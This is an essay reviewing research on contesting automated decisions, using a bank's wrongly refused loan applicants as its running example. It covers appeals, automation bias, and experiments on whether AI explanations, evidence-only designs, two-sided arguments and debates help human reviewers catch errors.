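Institutions should try to prevent mistakes rather than rely on people to report them, but that is not a reason to abolish appeals. In the example of the 200 wrongly refused applicants, abolishing appeals would make the two groups equal by leaving all of them without a loan. The bank would also lose complaints that could reveal a problem it had not anticipated.

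A better response is to make contesting easier for the people who find it hardest. Advisers could bring appeals on their behalf, and the institution could collect evidence it already has access to instead of asking for it again. But making appeals easier creates more work for reviewers. *AppealMod* adds steps to the appeal process to reduce the load on volunteer moderators, and a human individually reviews and answers the appeal of everyone who completes them. These steps are justified if they mainly discourage people with weak cases, but harmful if they discourage people who have little time or find writing difficult. An institution that uses them should therefore check who gives up.

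Institutions can also make some appeals unnecessary. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) suggest that letting people interact with a system, and check and correct the information it has used, could reduce the need to contest decisions afterwards. The Dutch police system already lets citizens check facts before it gives advice. Before deciding, a bank could ask every applicant with a career break the reason for it. This would help parents who would never have appealed.

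The bank may not think of parental leave until a refused applicant complains. Once it accepts her objection, it could use its records to find earlier applicants it refused because of a gap in employment, ask whether they had been on parental leave, and reconsider their applications without waiting for them to complain.

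## Do human reviewers correct the machine when they can see its reasons?

Once the bank has asked earlier applicants about their career breaks, someone has to decide whether to uphold their rejections. There is only weak evidence that reviewers who see the machine's reasons will confirm its good decisions and reverse its bad ones, although many proposals for contestable systems assume they will. Reviewers do better on some tasks than on others.

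In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared their assumption that people can oversee algorithms with existing research. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official understands the algorithm, can overrule it and does not rely on it too much. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

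Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and therefore examine a case less closely. A bank employee might confirm the system's decision to refuse the applicant even with her certificate of parental leave on the screen. Researchers call this an error of commission, as distinct from an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Green reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

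People also reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. American judges often overrule risk assessments that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may know things that the score leaves out, so an override is not necessarily a mistake, but that explains a consistent racial gap less convincingly. Green also mentions a more favourable case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

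A reviewer can also decline to decide until she knows more, which would often be the best response to an unexplained career break. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to do this, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In 2021, Green cited experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Language models have since made it easy to produce a fluent explanation for any answer, but most of the recent experiments have had similar results.

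Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People who saw written explanations accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who did not. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

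Explanations still raised accuracy, from about 62% to 65%, because participants followed the advice more often and it was usually right. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of it. This kind of improvement does not help an applicant who was wrongly refused. She needs reviewers to overturn the refusal, and participants missed about three in five wrong recommendations with or without explanations.

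Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. But the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy in this experiment. Both conclusions came from the same underlying model and could share its mistakes. An argument graph could mislead a reviewer in the same way if one language model wrote several supporting arguments that looked like independent confirmation.

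More persuasive explanations don't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a given income. Some saw only a language model's predictions, while others also saw explanations written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles detectably improved accuracy. People who saw explanations relied more on both correct and incorrect predictions, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell the two apart.

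*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw explanations by a language model were right 72.5% of the time. The group that saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest share of any group.

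One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. The explanations in the car experiment described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses two earlier experiments, estimates that most of the potential value of explanations comes from helping people use information in the case itself. In one of those experiments, where people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions.

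A reviewer can only partly check the reasons for a loan refusal against the applicant's file. The file can show that she had a gap in employment, but not that such gaps predict missed payments.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.35). The gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. A larger gain also does not show that people became better at catching errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

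### Evidence without a recommendation

Attempts to reduce over-reliance usually either explain the system or, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a design of the second kind called evaluative AI. The system can rule out unlikely options, but it does not have to recommend one. It provides evidence for and against any option the decision maker wants to examine. For a loan application, it would show a bank employee the applicant's steady income as evidence for lending and her career break as evidence against it, without recommending refusal.

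Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested this design with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. People who saw its recommendation agreed with its wrong predictions 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw only the evidence about all three price ranges. The evidence-only group also disagreed with correct predictions more often, 24.4% of the time compared with 17.8%. Both groups took about the same time.

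The new design looks better partly because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right more than about 76% of the time, the design would lead them to reject more additional correct predictions than additional wrong ones. A bank might still prefer the design if accepting a wrong prediction did more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement when people estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Participants in the evaluative group had to click a button to see evidence for or against, whereas Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start. Kornowicz reports that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. The tasks also differed, so the button may not explain the different results. Still,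 a bank should not assume its reviewers will open every argument available to them.

A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 fraudulent applications and 100 honest ones. Anna flags 70 of the fraudulent ones and 10 of the honest ones, while Ben flags 85 and 25. Both are right in 160 of the 200 cases, but Ben wrongly accuses 15 more honest people.

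Signal detection theory measures this difference with a criterion, c, which is higher for people who demand more evidence before they say yes. If H is the share of fraudulent applications a reviewer flags and F is the share of honest ones, then

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts each share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Anna's criterion is 0.38 and Ben's is −0.18.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied this measure to 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered people's criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore the evidence without a recommendation, it fell by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not detectably differ between the groups.

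Knowing more about the task did not protect people from this shift. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible as novices, but all their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles. An experiment mentioned in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence about professionals. It found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

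### Arguments on both sides

A system can also recommend a decision and present the case against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates, who judged a language model's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw four correct answers and four wrong ones. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answer:

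| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw either the full reasoning or arguments for and against an answer accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 points for people who saw the answer alone. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning mainly helped people accept correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones.

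Two-sided arguments would therefore be more useful to someone contesting a wrong decision. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements.

Experiments with debates also suggest that opposing arguments can help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AI systems or advice from a single AI that argued for a randomly chosen answer. The debates led to more accurate judgements overall, while the single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not it was right. Among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with a debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant.

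Judging by its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helps human judges too. The title also suggests that a bank could not expect the same benefit if it replaced its reviewer with a weaker AI model.

Showing reviewers both sides does little to prevent mistakes when the wrong option has the better evidence. In Le and colleagues' study, the evidence for one house favoured a medium price although the correct answer was high, and all the participants chose medium. A bank's system could mislead reviewers in the same way if it presented several sound arguments about risk but lacked the one about parental leave.

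### What the institution has to supply

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) separates what a user interface can do for reviewers from the wider conditions they need. An interface can hide the recommendation or place objections beside it, but it can't give reviewers enough time to read them. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. At those speeds, a reviewer would finish about 74 cases an hour instead of 125. Real loan files take longer, but a manager who based targets on the faster method would discourage reviewers from exploring the evidence.

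Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision, which is already part of the legal test of genuine human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career. This is hard to ensure in lending. If a reviewer grants a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to her. If she confirms a wrong refusal, the mistake will probably go unnoticed, because the bank does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A cautious reviewer would therefore confirm too many refusals, however clearly the system displayed its reasons.

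The bank could reduce this pressure by testing whether its reviewers catch mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers with some cases known to be wrong. The bank could also mix such cases and correct decisions into their ordinary work to see whether they miss errors or overrule the system too often.

Information may matter even more. In many of these experiments, people had the same information about the case as the AI, so they could improve on its answer only by reasoning better. A reviewer who receives a certificate of parental leave has information that the bank's model lacked. An appeal also directs her to a particular point. The experiments are therefore better evidence about routine checks of automated decisions than about appeals, where human review is more likely to work.

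Green proposes requiring public agencies to write a report that explains why an algorithm is suitable and provides evidence that any planned human oversight works. An agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. Green argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must overrule it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green also objects that human oversight lets agencies shift blame to the people who operate their systems. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that if scores may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them.

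His proposal would prevent some mistakes that individual reviewers would struggle to correct. But it cannot replace individual review, because even a careful agency could overlook a case such as parental leave.

### Would an argument graph make review easier?

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* argues that reviewers would correct the machine if they could see its reasons. A reviewer could challenge a single step, add a missing consideration or identify an unstated assumption, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole recommendation. The paper compares this approach to evaluative AI. The LSAT result supports the idea that people can find errors when they can check the reasoning, and Palod and colleagues' experiment gives modest support to showing counterarguments.

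There is also evidence for the opposing worry, that a graph makes a framework seem more authoritative even though the reviewer cannot see what it omits. Green cites simulated court cases in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score. Mishra and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

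These findings are compatible because they concern different mistakes. If the graph includes an argument that the applicant has no proof of her parental leave, a reviewer can look for the certificate and correct the argument. If the graph contains only INCOME and BREAK, the reviewer has to think of parental leave on her own, and a tidy diagram may make her less likely to look for anything else. The applicant can notice that omission much more easily, so readable reasons are most useful to a reviewer who also has the applicant's objection.

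This is an inference from related research, since none of these experiments gave reviewers an argument graph they could edit. A direct test would need some files where the graph contains a false argument and others where it omits a decisive argument that a careful reader could find in the documents. If the graph helped reviewers correct false arguments but made them miss more omissions, a bank could have them read the file and the applicant's letter before seeing the graph. But delaying the graph alone may not be enough. In an earlier experiment that Kornowicz cites, people who received the AI's recommendation only on request or after a wait relied less on wrong advice but did not perform better overall.
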